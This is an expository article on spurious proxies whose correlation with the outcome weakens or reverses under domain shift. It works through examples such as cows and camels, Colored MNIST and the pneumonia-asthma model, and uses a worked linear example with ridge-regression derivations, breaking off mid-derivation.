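# Spurious proxies and sign-flipping correlations under domain shift

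## Predictors, domains and a running example

A predictor is a rule that estimates an unknown quantity, the outcome, from known quantities, its inputs. Machine-learning systems derive such rules from past examples, and the rules often rely on proxies, which are inputs that correlate with the outcome without causing it. In a new setting, a proxy's correlation with the outcome may weaken, which reduces accuracy, or it may change sign, so that a value that used to indicate a high outcome now indicates a low one. A predictor that relies on the proxy can then do worse than a rule that ignores the inputs.

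*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the training method of that name, illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Someone trains a neural network to tell the two animals apart using labeled photographs. Most of the cows happen to stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on similar pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

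This thought experiment has a precedent in real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on three pictures of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another seaside picture, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

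### Source, target and ordinary training

The source domain is the setting that supplies the training data, and the target domain is the setting where people use the predictor. Many papers call the outcome the "target variable", but below, "target" always refers to the domain. Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution of inputs and outcome, and a domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. A change of country, hospital, camera or year can cause one.

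Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By this definition, whether a proxy is spurious depends on where it will be used. Grass is a good sign of a cow for a farmer who only ever photographs one meadow, but it becomes a spurious proxy once the predictor must also work on beaches.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set it out as follows. The ideal predictor f would minimise the expected error over the whole distribution, the population risk. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimises the average over the n examples at hand instead:

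(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of example i, tᵢ for its outcome, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference. When the data come from several source domains, ERM pools them and minimises the average penalty over all the examples. An input gets weight because it lowers the average error on the training data, whether it is a cause or a proxy, and pasture lowers that error a great deal.

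Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also split a predictor into two stages. The first stage turns the raw inputs into a summary, called the representation. The second computes the prediction from that summary alone, so information the representation leaves out cannot affect the prediction.

### Why a held-out sample does not help

The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. This catches a predictor that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on pasture, because the held-out pictures come from the source domain too. Their average error estimates the expected error in the source domain, and a larger held-out sample only makes that estimate more precise. Two rules that agree on source-like examples will get the same score, however much they disagree on beach pictures.

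In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing on new pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position. If the stars and moons had swapped corners, a pure position rule would have been wrong every time.

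The same problem appears in real data, though in a milder form. Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. On whole images, the error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Anyone who had only the first result would have expected about half the errors that the second test produced. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them did not shrink, so the wider scenery is probably not the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations. The overall mix of species was similar in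 the two groups and probably does not account for the gap. These results do not amount to a reversal, because a classifier that is right 59% of the time with 15 kinds of animal to choose from is still far better than chance. *WildIng* (2026) combines these data with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to study shifts between regions.

Standard practice makes unstable relations even harder to detect. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it also destroys the record of what changes from one writer to the next, which one would need to tell a stable relation from an unstable one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that choosing a model by its score on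 held-out source data assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.

To expose a proxy, a test has to break up the pairings found in training. Researchers now do this when testing robot control models that take a camera image and a verbal instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes training data in which an irrelevant visual cue tends to accompany a particular task. One evaluation keeps these pairings, while the other pairs each cue with a different task and measures how often the robot attempts the cue's usual task instead of the one in the instruction.

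### Scoring a predictor with R²

For numerical outcomes the score used below is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outcome)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1. A predictor that always guesses the outcome's mean has an R² of 0, because its mean squared error equals the variance. R² has no lower limit. If the outcome has variance 5 and the mean squared error is 10, R² is −1, and the user would have done better by guessing the mean. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R² as the standard measure for regression because an error figure is hard to interpret on its own. A mean squared error of 0.7 can be excellent or poor, depending on how much the outcome varies.

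In ordinary linear regression, R² is never negative on the data used for fitting, because the line can take any slope and intercept and so never fits worse than a flat line. Chicco and colleagues note that negative values appear when something constrains the line. A predictor applied to a new domain is constrained in this way because its slope was already fitted in the old domain.

R² can be negative even when a relation has not reversed. For example, if a predictor gets the direction of every deviation from the mean right but triples its size, each error is twice the true deviation. The mean squared error is then four times the variance, so R² is −3, even though the predictor's correlation with the outcome is 1.

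### How much of the target domain the learner can see

Domain generalisation and domain adaptation both aim for good predictions in a new domain, the target. In domain generalisation, the learner trains on labelled data from one or more source domains and has no data from the target. In domain adaptation, it also has some target data. In their survey of both problems, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note that the target data typically have few or no labels.

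The less target data a method has, the more it must assume. Without any, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write, one must assume that some statistical regularity holds across the training and test domains, and methods differ in which regularity they assume. Unlabelled target data show how the inputs have changed. Unlabelled beach photographs, for example, show that the grass is gone, but not which pictures contain cows. A few labels would give some information about that too.

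### Reading a causal graph

Knowing what causes what makes it easier to decide which regularities to trust. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in European countries reasonably well. There is no direct causal link between the two, so changing the stork population would not change the birth rate, even though a statistical model might predict that it would. According to the paper, such a model is accurate only under identical experimental conditions.

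In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each direct causal influence is an arrow. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y and Y is a child of X. Any variable that can be reached from X by following the arrows is a descendant of X. In the stork example, a third variable, perhaps the size of the country, might have one arrow to storks and another to births. Storks and births are then correlated even though no arrow joins them.

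Each point has a structural equation, which computes the variable from its parents and random noise. These equations are useful for domain shift because an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves all the others unchanged, a property that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) expresses the same idea in terms of probabilities. The joint distribution is a product of modules, one for each variable given its parents, and intervening on some variables leaves the modules of the rest unchanged. One can then describe a domain shift by listing the modules that differ. Autonomy is an assumption about the world, and data from a single domain cannot confirm it.

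Graphs also show which variables carry information about the outcome. The outcome's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of those children. *Learning causal representations for robust domain adaptation* (2020) gives its defining property, which is that no other variable adds information about the outcome once the values in the blanket are known. The other parents are included because they can help predict the outcome once the children's values are known. For example, if flu and malaria both cause fever, a positive malaria test in a patient with a fever makes flu less likely, even though neither disease causes the other.

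The Markov blanket identifies which variables are informative within one domain, but those variables may not be stable across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a small model with a cause, an outcome and an effect of the outcome. The effect is in the blanket because it is a child of the outcome, but its equation may be quite different in a new domain. An effect can therefore be a spurious proxy too.

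### The running example

A small linear model is enough to quantify all this. It is adapted from the motivating example in Javidian (2026). *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* uses that example to compare a compressed predictor that sees every input with one that sees only the Markov blanket. The version here omits the original's block of nuisance variables, which shift with the domain and have no bearing on the outcome. It keeps the drivers' variance of 1 and the flip of the proxies' coefficient from +1 to −1. The signal's variance of 4 and the noise variances of 1 are added here to keep the arithmetic easy. Results that depend on these added values are calculations on the adapted model, not findings of the paper.

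| Quantity | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal drivers C₁, …, Cₖ | independent, mean 0, variance 1 | same |
| Causal signal G = w′C | variance V = 4 | same |
| Outcome T | G + noise of variance 1 | same |
| Proxies S₁, …, Sₘ | Sⱼ = aG + noise of variance 1, with a = +1 | Sⱼ = aG + noise of variance 1, with a = −1 |
| Best achievable R² | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.8 |

The drivers C are the direct causes of the outcome. The notation w′C means their weighted sum, w₁C₁ + … + wₖCₖ, and its variance V is the sum of the squared weights. Four drivers with a weight of 1 each give V = 4, and so does a single driver with a weight of 2. All noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0, independent of one another and of the drivers. The number of proxies, m, is not fixed.

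For example, let G be how ill a patient is, T the length of the hospital stay, and the proxies various measures of how much the ward staff write down. In one hospital, illness prolongs the stay and the staff write more about sicker patients. In another, illness also prolongs the stay, but the sickest patients have separate intensive-care files and short ward notes, so the proxies are negatively correlated with illness.

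In the causal graph, each driver has an arrow to T and to every proxy. No arrow connects T and a proxy in either direction. T has no children, so its Markov blanket consists only of its parents, the drivers C. The domain affects only the proxies.

Someone who knew the drivers and their weights exactly would predict G, and the only error left would be the noise in T, which has variance 1. The outcome's variance is V + 1 = 5, so the highest achievable R² is ρ = 1 − 1/(V + 1) = V/(V + 1) = 0.8. No predictor can exceed this in either domain, because the noise in T is independent of every input.

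The distribution of T given C is the same in both domains. So is the distribution of T given both C and S, since the proxies add no information about T once the drivers are known. But the distribution of T given S alone changes. High values of S go with high outcomes in the source domain and with low outcomes in the target domain. This change can be detected only by comparing the proxies with the drivers or the outcome. Each proxy has mean 0 and variance 5 in both domains, and the correlations among the proxies are also the same, because flipping the sign of G in all of them at once cancels out.

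## Unstable proxies and what happens when their sign reverses

The proxies in the running example do not cause the outcome, and their relation to it differs between the two domains. People often use "spurious" for both properties, but an input can have either one without the other. Only the second, instability, hurts a predictor when it is used in a new domain.

### Non-causal inputs can be stable

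A working thermometer's reading is an excellent guide to the air temperature across seasons and climates, even though it does not cause that temperature. Warming the bulb with a hand raises the reading without warming the room, but ignoring the reading would not improve an estimate of the temperature. The relation changes only when something interferes with the instrument, such as direct sunlight.

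An outcome's relationship to its direct causes can also change between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the expected outcome, given its direct causes, stays the same across the domains they consider, because arbitrary changes to the outcome's own equation would make prediction impossible.

The thermometer reading is an effect of the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues' model of a cause, an outcome and an effect shows what ordinary training does with such an input:

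X₁ = noise of variance σ²

T = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = T + noise of variance 1

Here X₁ causes the outcome T, and T causes X₂. There are two source domains, which differ only in σ²: it is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression, which picks the coefficients with the smallest mean squared error, gives these results:

| Inputs used | Coefficients | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
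| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

A regression on both inputs puts more than 90% of the weight on the effect, X₂, because X₂ differs from the outcome by noise of variance 1, while X₁ differs from it by noise of variance 10 or 20. But only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both domains.

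The coefficient of X₂ changes even though the equation for X₂ is the same in both domains, because the best estimate of T from a noisy reading depends on how much T varies, and T varies more in the second domain. The same is true of a thermometer, though the effect is negligible if the thermometer is precise. The change here is also small, from 0.952 to 0.976, and someone who saw only these two domains might well call X₂ stable.

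Arjovsky and colleagues allow much larger changes, including a domain that fixes X₂ at one million. The two-input rule fitted at σ² = 10 would then predict an outcome of about 909,000, while the rule "predict X₁" would do as well as before. Predicting X₁ is the only rule whose worst error over all the domains they allow is finite. A sign reversal is a less extreme change, but it still does severe damage to the two-input rule. The paper does not include this calculation, but its equations give the two-input rule an R² of 0.95 in the source domain with σ² = 10, compared with 0.5 for X₁ alone. If X₂ becomes −T plus noise, the R² of the two-input rule drops to −2.5, which is worse than always predicting the mean outcome, while X₁ alone stays at 0.5.

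Whether an effect such as X₂ is spurious therefore depends on what can change between domains. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) hold all causal relations fixed and let only the non-causal associations vary. In one of their examples, the outcome is the star rating of a film review and the inputs are its words, which they treat as effects of the rating. A low opinion of a film produces negative words in every domain they consider, so those words are a stable proxy. In the wider class of domains that Arjovsky and colleagues consider, the equation linking opinions to words could itself change, and the same words would be spurious. Using the wider class protects against more kinds of change, but in the three-variable model it means accepting an R² of 0.5 when 0.95 is available for as long as nothing disturbs X₂.

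### Siblings and selected samples

A proxy can be an effect of the outcome or a sibling, meaning that it shares a cause with the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), people who sleep in their clothes tend to have a headache the next morning. Alcohol causes both, and the association disappears among people who drank the same amount. Sleeping fully dressed might predict headaches fairly well in a student residence, but it would probably predict them poorly among soldiers on exercise, who sleep dressed for other reasons. The proxies in the running example are also siblings of the outcome, because the causal signal G affects both.

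Veitch and colleagues give an example from online shopping. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, book reviews will be more positive and will also collect more "helpful" votes. A predictor of helpfulness may then learn to score cheerful language higher, even if cheerfulness itself has no effect on votes.

An association can also arise without a common cause, from how the sample is collected. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) call the shared-cause pattern a fork and contrast it with a collider, in which two variables affect a third. Looking only at cases with a particular value of that third variable makes the other two correlated. For example, flu and malaria are correlated among patients with a fever. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the training data include only films with at least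 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score within the sample, though it may not among films in general.

### What turns an association around

A change of selection can flip such an association. In the film example, suppose that half the films in each genre are good, so genre carries no information about quality. If one website drops the bad horror films, all of its horror films are good but only half of its romantic comedies are, so horror is a sign of higher quality. If another website drops the bad romantic comedies instead, horror is a sign of lower quality there. A predictor trained on the first site and used on the second would get the direction wrong, even though both sites select from the same films.

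Suppose that a hidden common cause U linearly affects the proxy with coefficient a and the outcome with coefficient b, and that nothing else connects the two. Their covariance is then a·b·Var(U). Veitch and colleagues consider domains that differ in the distribution of the common cause, for example because books are rare in the training data and common in use. In this linear model, such a shift can strengthen, weaken or remove the association, but it cannot reverse the sign because a variance is never negative. The sign reverses only if a or b changes sign, as a does in the running example.

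Two common causes that pull in opposite directions can produce a reversal without any change in the coefficients. Return to the hospital stays and the ward notes, and suppose that illness lengthens both, while a shortage of staff lengthens stays but shortens notes:

notes = illness − shortage + noise

stay = illness + shortage + noise

If illness, shortage and the noise terms are all independent, the covariance of notes and stay is Var(illness) − Var(shortage). In a hospital where illness has variance 4 and shortage has variance 1, the covariance is +3, and long notes tend to go with long stays. If a second hospital has the same equations but the two variances are swapped, the covariance is −3, and long notes tend to go with short stays.

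### Asthma and pneumonia

People's decisions can create an association that a change of policy can then undo. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

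The pattern was in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues this care was so effective that their risk of dying fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have classed them as low-risk and sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers kept it out of the planned clinical trial. The rule-based model had linked asthma to lower risk, so the network had surely learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also linked asthma to lower risk, but they could correct the weight by hand. Years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found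 the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason.

The claim that the association would reverse without the extra care is an inference; nobody in the project observed a reversal. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics have much higher risk "if not hospitalized", but they give no death rates for asthmatics whom doctors sent home. The explanation for the pattern is based on what doctors told the researchers. According to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the doctors thought that such patients "probably" went to hospital or intensive care at once, and probably also sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) also describes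 the extra care only as the "likely cause" of the pattern. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) concludes only that the outcomes of asthma patients treated at home would "likely be worse" than the model predicted, which is a weaker claim than a reversal.

The inference is plausible, since the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But figures from *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* suggest that extra care may not be the whole explanation. The paper covers intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Since both groups were in intensive care, admission there cannot by itself explain the gap. These are crude rates for a different illness, and 6 of the 17 patients with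 an acute worsening of asthma died. Still, if asthma patients also do better for some other reason, sending them home might weaken the association without reversing it.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) treats the case as a change of question. The project's researchers could use the data to estimate how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive at home. They explicitly assumed that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients. Caruana makes the related point that an insurer setting aside money for future care should use the asthma pattern, because the association is stable as long as patients keep receiving the usual treatment.

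Asthma is better described as a cause with an unstable relation to the outcome than as a clear case of a proxy. It probably affects the risk of death both by making pneumonia more dangerous and by prompting doctors to act. The association in the data combines these effects, and the second depends on hospital policy. The 46 recorded features covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not intensive care, so no model trained on them could separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of treatment.

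### Noise, lost signals and Simpson's paradox

An irrelevant input has no relation to the outcome in either domain. With unlimited training data it would get no weight, but in a small sample it may get some by chance. In the running example, a weight of 0.1 on an unrelated input of variance 5 adds 0.05 to the mean squared error and lowers R² by 0.01. The added error is the same in the source and target domains, so it can be detected in a held-out sample from the source domain, whereas a sign reversal that occurs only in the target domain cannot.

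A proxy may also correlate with the outcome in the source domain but not in the target domain, as when the soldiers' clothes do not predict their headaches. A predictor that relied on the proxy loses information, but the correlation does not reverse.

Simpson's paradox is another kind of reversal, in which an association in a whole population appears, disappears or changes direction once one divides the population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with figures that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Half of the treated patients recovered (20 of 40), and so did half of the untreated ones (6 of 12), so the treatment looks useless. Yet the treated patients did better within each sex. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated patients, and among women, 12 of 27 did, compared with 2 of 5. This difference disappears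 in the overall figures because men recovered more often than women and made up a smaller share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

A reversal between domains involves the same two variables in two different populations, whereas Simpson's paradox involves one population, examined as a whole or in groups. In the running example, the proxies' correlation with the outcome goes from positive to negative without any division into groups. The two phenomena can still be connected. If an association is negative in a mixed population but positive among men and among women, it will reverse when a predictor trained on the mixed population is used in a men's clinic.

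Pooling target examples can conceal failures for a similar reason. Across many models, higher accuracy on source data usually goes with higher accuracy on target data, and some researchers take this as evidence that harmful proxies are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that this pattern can come from pooling different kinds of target examples, and that it does not hold within some subsets of the target data.

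### The cost of a reversal

The running example makes it possible to calculate the cost. The derivation does not come from Javidian's paper.

Suppose that a predictor uses the average of all m proxies. Because their noise terms are independent, they cancel out as m grows. With 100 proxies, the noise left in the average has variance 0.01, compared with 4 for the signal. Ignoring this remainder, the average proxy equals G in the source domain. A predictor can therefore obtain G from the drivers, from the proxies or from a mixture of both. The reliance share α is the fraction of its total weight on G that the proxies carry:

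prediction = (1 − α) · G + α · (average proxy)

In the source domain this equals G for every α, so R² is always ρ = 0.8, and a predictor that uses only causes scores the same as one that uses only proxies.

Now let κ be the proxies' coefficient in the target domain divided by their coefficient in the source domain. A value of 1 means no change, 0 means that the signal has vanished, and −1 means a full reversal. The average proxy in the target domain is κG, so the prediction becomes

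(1 − α) · G + α · κG = (1 − α(1 − κ)) · G

The outcome is G plus noise of variance 1. The error is therefore α(1 − κ) · G plus that noise, and the mean squared error is α²(1 − κ)²V + 1. Dividing by the outcome's variance, V + 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

target R² = ρ(1 − α²(1 − κ)²)

| Reliance share α | Source R² | Target R², signal halved (κ = 0.5) | Target R², signal vanished (κ = 0) | Target R², signal reversed (κ = −1) |
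|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | −2.40 |

If the predictor relies only on proxies and their signal vanishes, it predicts the mean for everyone and R² is 0. If the signal reverses, it predicts −G instead of G. The error then contains twice the signal, so R² is −3ρ = −2.4.

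Under a full reversal, R² reaches zero at α = ½, where the contributions of the drivers and the proxies cancel exactly. Above that, the proxies outweigh the drivers, and the predictor gives the sickest patients the shortest predicted stays. The loss in R² grows with the square of α, so relying slightly on proxies does little harm. At α = 0.25, even a full reversal only lowers R² from 0.8 to 0.6.

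Proxies that weaken without changing sign (κ between 0 and 1) cannot push R² below zero, but a partial reversal with κ = −0.5 makes R² negative once α exceeds two thirds. Because R² depends on κ only through (1 − κ)², proxies whose coefficient triples (κ = 3) lower R² by the same amount as proxies that fully reverse (κ = −1). When R² is negative, the sign of the correlation between predictions and outcomes distinguishes the two cases.

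The formula also assumes that all the proxies change together. If half of them reversed and the other half stayed the same, their average would contain no signal, and the effect would be the same as when κ = 0.

More source data would not help, because the relation has changed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a hidden variable affects both the outcome and a proxy, and the proxy's sign flips between the training and test environments. The ERM predictor's test error was about 18 times its training error, regardless of sample size. In the running example, with α = 1, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 17. Both ratios depend on the chosen noise levels, so it is a coincidence that they are close.

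### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a classification task with the same problem, to test their remedy. MNIST digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. They then switch a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Last, they colour each digit red or green to match its final label, with random exceptions. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

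Colour is thus an effect of the label, like X₂ in the three-variable model. Qin and colleagues instead trace the correlation in similarly biased data to a collider, the representation that the network learns. They argue that ERM fails on such data, whereas it should succeed if a hidden common cause linked colour and label. This argument is unconvincing because ERM uses any input that lowers the training error, so one cannot infer the source of the correlation from its failure.

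Over the two training domains together, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape indicate the same label, a classifier has nothing to decide. When they conflict, one of them is right:

- Colour is right and shape is wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125.
- Shape is right and colour is wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125.

When colour and shape conflict, colour is therefore right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule in training follows colour and ignores shape. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain. A rule that followed shape would be right 75% of the time in all three domains, which is 10 percentage points lower in training but 65 points higher in the test domain.

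The measured result was close to this. Over ten runs, a network trained with ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, where random guessing would give 50%. A training accuracy above 85% suggests that the network memorised some individual pictures. The test accuracy is consistent with the network following shape in about one out of nine cases where shape and colour conflicted, and colour in the rest. The network scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test when trained on the same digits without colour, so it could learn shape but mostly did not use it when colour was available.

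Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with labels of +1 and −1. They then calculate the prediction that minimises the squared error in training. It is 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and −0.31 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. The prediction always has the sign that colour indicates, and a conflicting shape only makes it less confident. After the colours flip, the sign is wrong 90% of the time. The loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.985, while always predicting zero would give 0.5. The paper does not convert these results to R², but doing so gives −0.97 for this prediction and 0.25 for a rule based on shape alone.

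The result is different if shape is the better guide. In another version of the task, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. The sign of the best training prediction then always follows shape, so its accuracy is still 90% after colour's agreement drops to 10%, and checking accuracy alone would not reveal that the predictor uses colour. Yet the loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, because the prediction is now less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. This corresponds to a reliance share below one half, where the reversal increases the loss but the predictor remains better than a constant guess.

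Colored MNIST includes a reversed correlation by design, but many other benchmarks do not. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive a condition under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on non-causal inputs. The correlation between these inputs and the label must reverse in the target data, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in such correlations, and ERM often achieves the highest target accuracy on them.

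## Why many proxies can outweigh a few causes

A high reliance share harms predictions when the proxies reverse, but it is not obvious why training would produce one. In the running example, the proxies add no information once the drivers are known. Suppose an analyst fits ordinary least squares to all the drivers and proxies, with unlimited data. Any weight on a proxy would add that proxy's noise to the prediction and raise the error. The best fit therefore has α = 0, however many proxies there are.

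Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a version of this for finite samples in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They split each input into a core part, on which the outcome depends, and a spurious part that only correlates with the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they swap in the core part of an unrelated example, such as putting a truck in front of the blue background of a boat picture. If the predictions still covary with the original label "boat", the model must be relying on the background. With at least as many examples as input features, unpenalised linear regression shows zero reliance on average.

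Yet the Colored MNIST results show that trained predictors do rely on proxies, so this idealised regression must leave out something that explains why.

### Penalties on the weights

With limited data, least squares also fits some of the noise, which often makes the weights larger than necessary. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the average squared error. Weight decay, a routine setting in neural-network training, works much the same way. The penalty applies equally to drivers and proxies, which is enough to give the proxies an advantage.

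The following derivation is a calculation on the running example, not a published result, and it assumes unlimited data. The proxies are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight. Let s be their combined weight, which gives each proxy s/m, and let each driver get c times its true weight. In the source domain:

prediction = c · G + s · (average proxy)

Ridge regression then minimises

V(1 − c − s)² + s²/m + 1 + λ(c²V + s²/m)

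The first term is the part of the signal that the prediction misses, the second is the noise left in the average proxy, and the 1 is the noise in T. In the penalty, the squares of the driver weights sum to c²V. Each of the m proxy weights is s/m, so their squares sum to s²/m.

Now hold the total c + s fixed and ask how best to split it. The terms that depend on the split are λV·c² and ((1 + λ)/m)·s². At the minimum, moving a little weight from the drivers to the proxies must leave their sum unchanged, so λV·c = ((1 + λ)/m)·s. The reliance share s/(c + s) is therefore

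α = λmV / (λmV + λ + 1)

Without a penalty, α is 0, as before. With a penalty, α rises towards 1 as the number of proxies grows, because many small weights are penalized less than a few large ones. The squared weights sum to 4 if the predictor gets the whole signal from the drivers, but to only 0.01 if it gets the signal from 100 proxies with a weight of 0.01 on each. Using the proxies adds some noise, but with 100 of them the variance of that noise is also only 0.01.

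The results below use λ = 0.1 and include the small losses from shrunken weights and leftover proxy noise, which the earlier formula for the target R² leaves out.

| Number of proxies m | Reliance share α | Source R² | Target R² after full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.784 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.788 | −1.15 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.798 | −2.23 |

On held-out source data, the predictor with 100 proxies has an R² 0.005 higher than the predictor with none, so anyone using that data to choose between them would pick the one with 100. After a reversal, its R² is about 3 lower than that of the predictor with none. With one or ten proxies, the source R² is lower than with none by 0.01 or less, which would hardly alarm anyone.

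Proxies can still outweigh the causes under a weaker penalty, but it takes more of them. They carry more than half of the weight once m reaches 3 when λ is 0.1, 26 when λ is 0.01, and 251 when λ is 0.001. The effect also persists if every input is first rescaled to variance 1, as many analysts do. Rescaling makes each proxy's weight larger and therefore more heavily penalized, but in the running example it lowers α only to 0.21, 0.73 and 0.96 for 1, 10 and 100 proxies.

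With unlimited data, an analyst who tuned λ on the source domain would set it to zero and get α = 0. When data are limited, tuning can favor a penalty that increases reliance on the spurious part. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per input, the λ with the lowest expected error on new source data is greater than zero and lies in a range where this reliance still rises with λ. In their simulations, a stronger penalty around λ = 0.1 lowered the source test error and raised the reliance.

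At very large λ, their measure of reliance falls back to zero because all predictions shrink towards zero. The reliance share does not fall. In the running example with ten proxies, it approaches 0.98 as λ grows, so nearly all of the remaining prediction comes from the proxies.

Bombari and Mondelli also find that reliance tends to be higher when the spurious inputs vary mostly along one direction. A block of proxies that share a signal is an extreme case. In the running example, 100 proxies have a variance of 401 along their common direction and 1 along every other. In a test on photographs of boats and trucks, they evened out the variance of the backgrounds, which reduced the reliance on them. Colour in Colored MNIST has a similar advantage. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), colour accounts for about 25% of the variance in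 a version where it matches the label 90% of the time.

### Causes measured with error

Now drop the penalty and suppose that nobody can observe the drivers exactly. Laboratory values and vital signs, for example, show only roughly how ill a patient is. Let the measured drivers provide a reading of G with an error of variance τ², independent of everything else. The best predictor weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The reading has precision 1/τ², and the average of m proxies has precision m. On the running example, this gives

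α = mτ² / (mτ² + 1)

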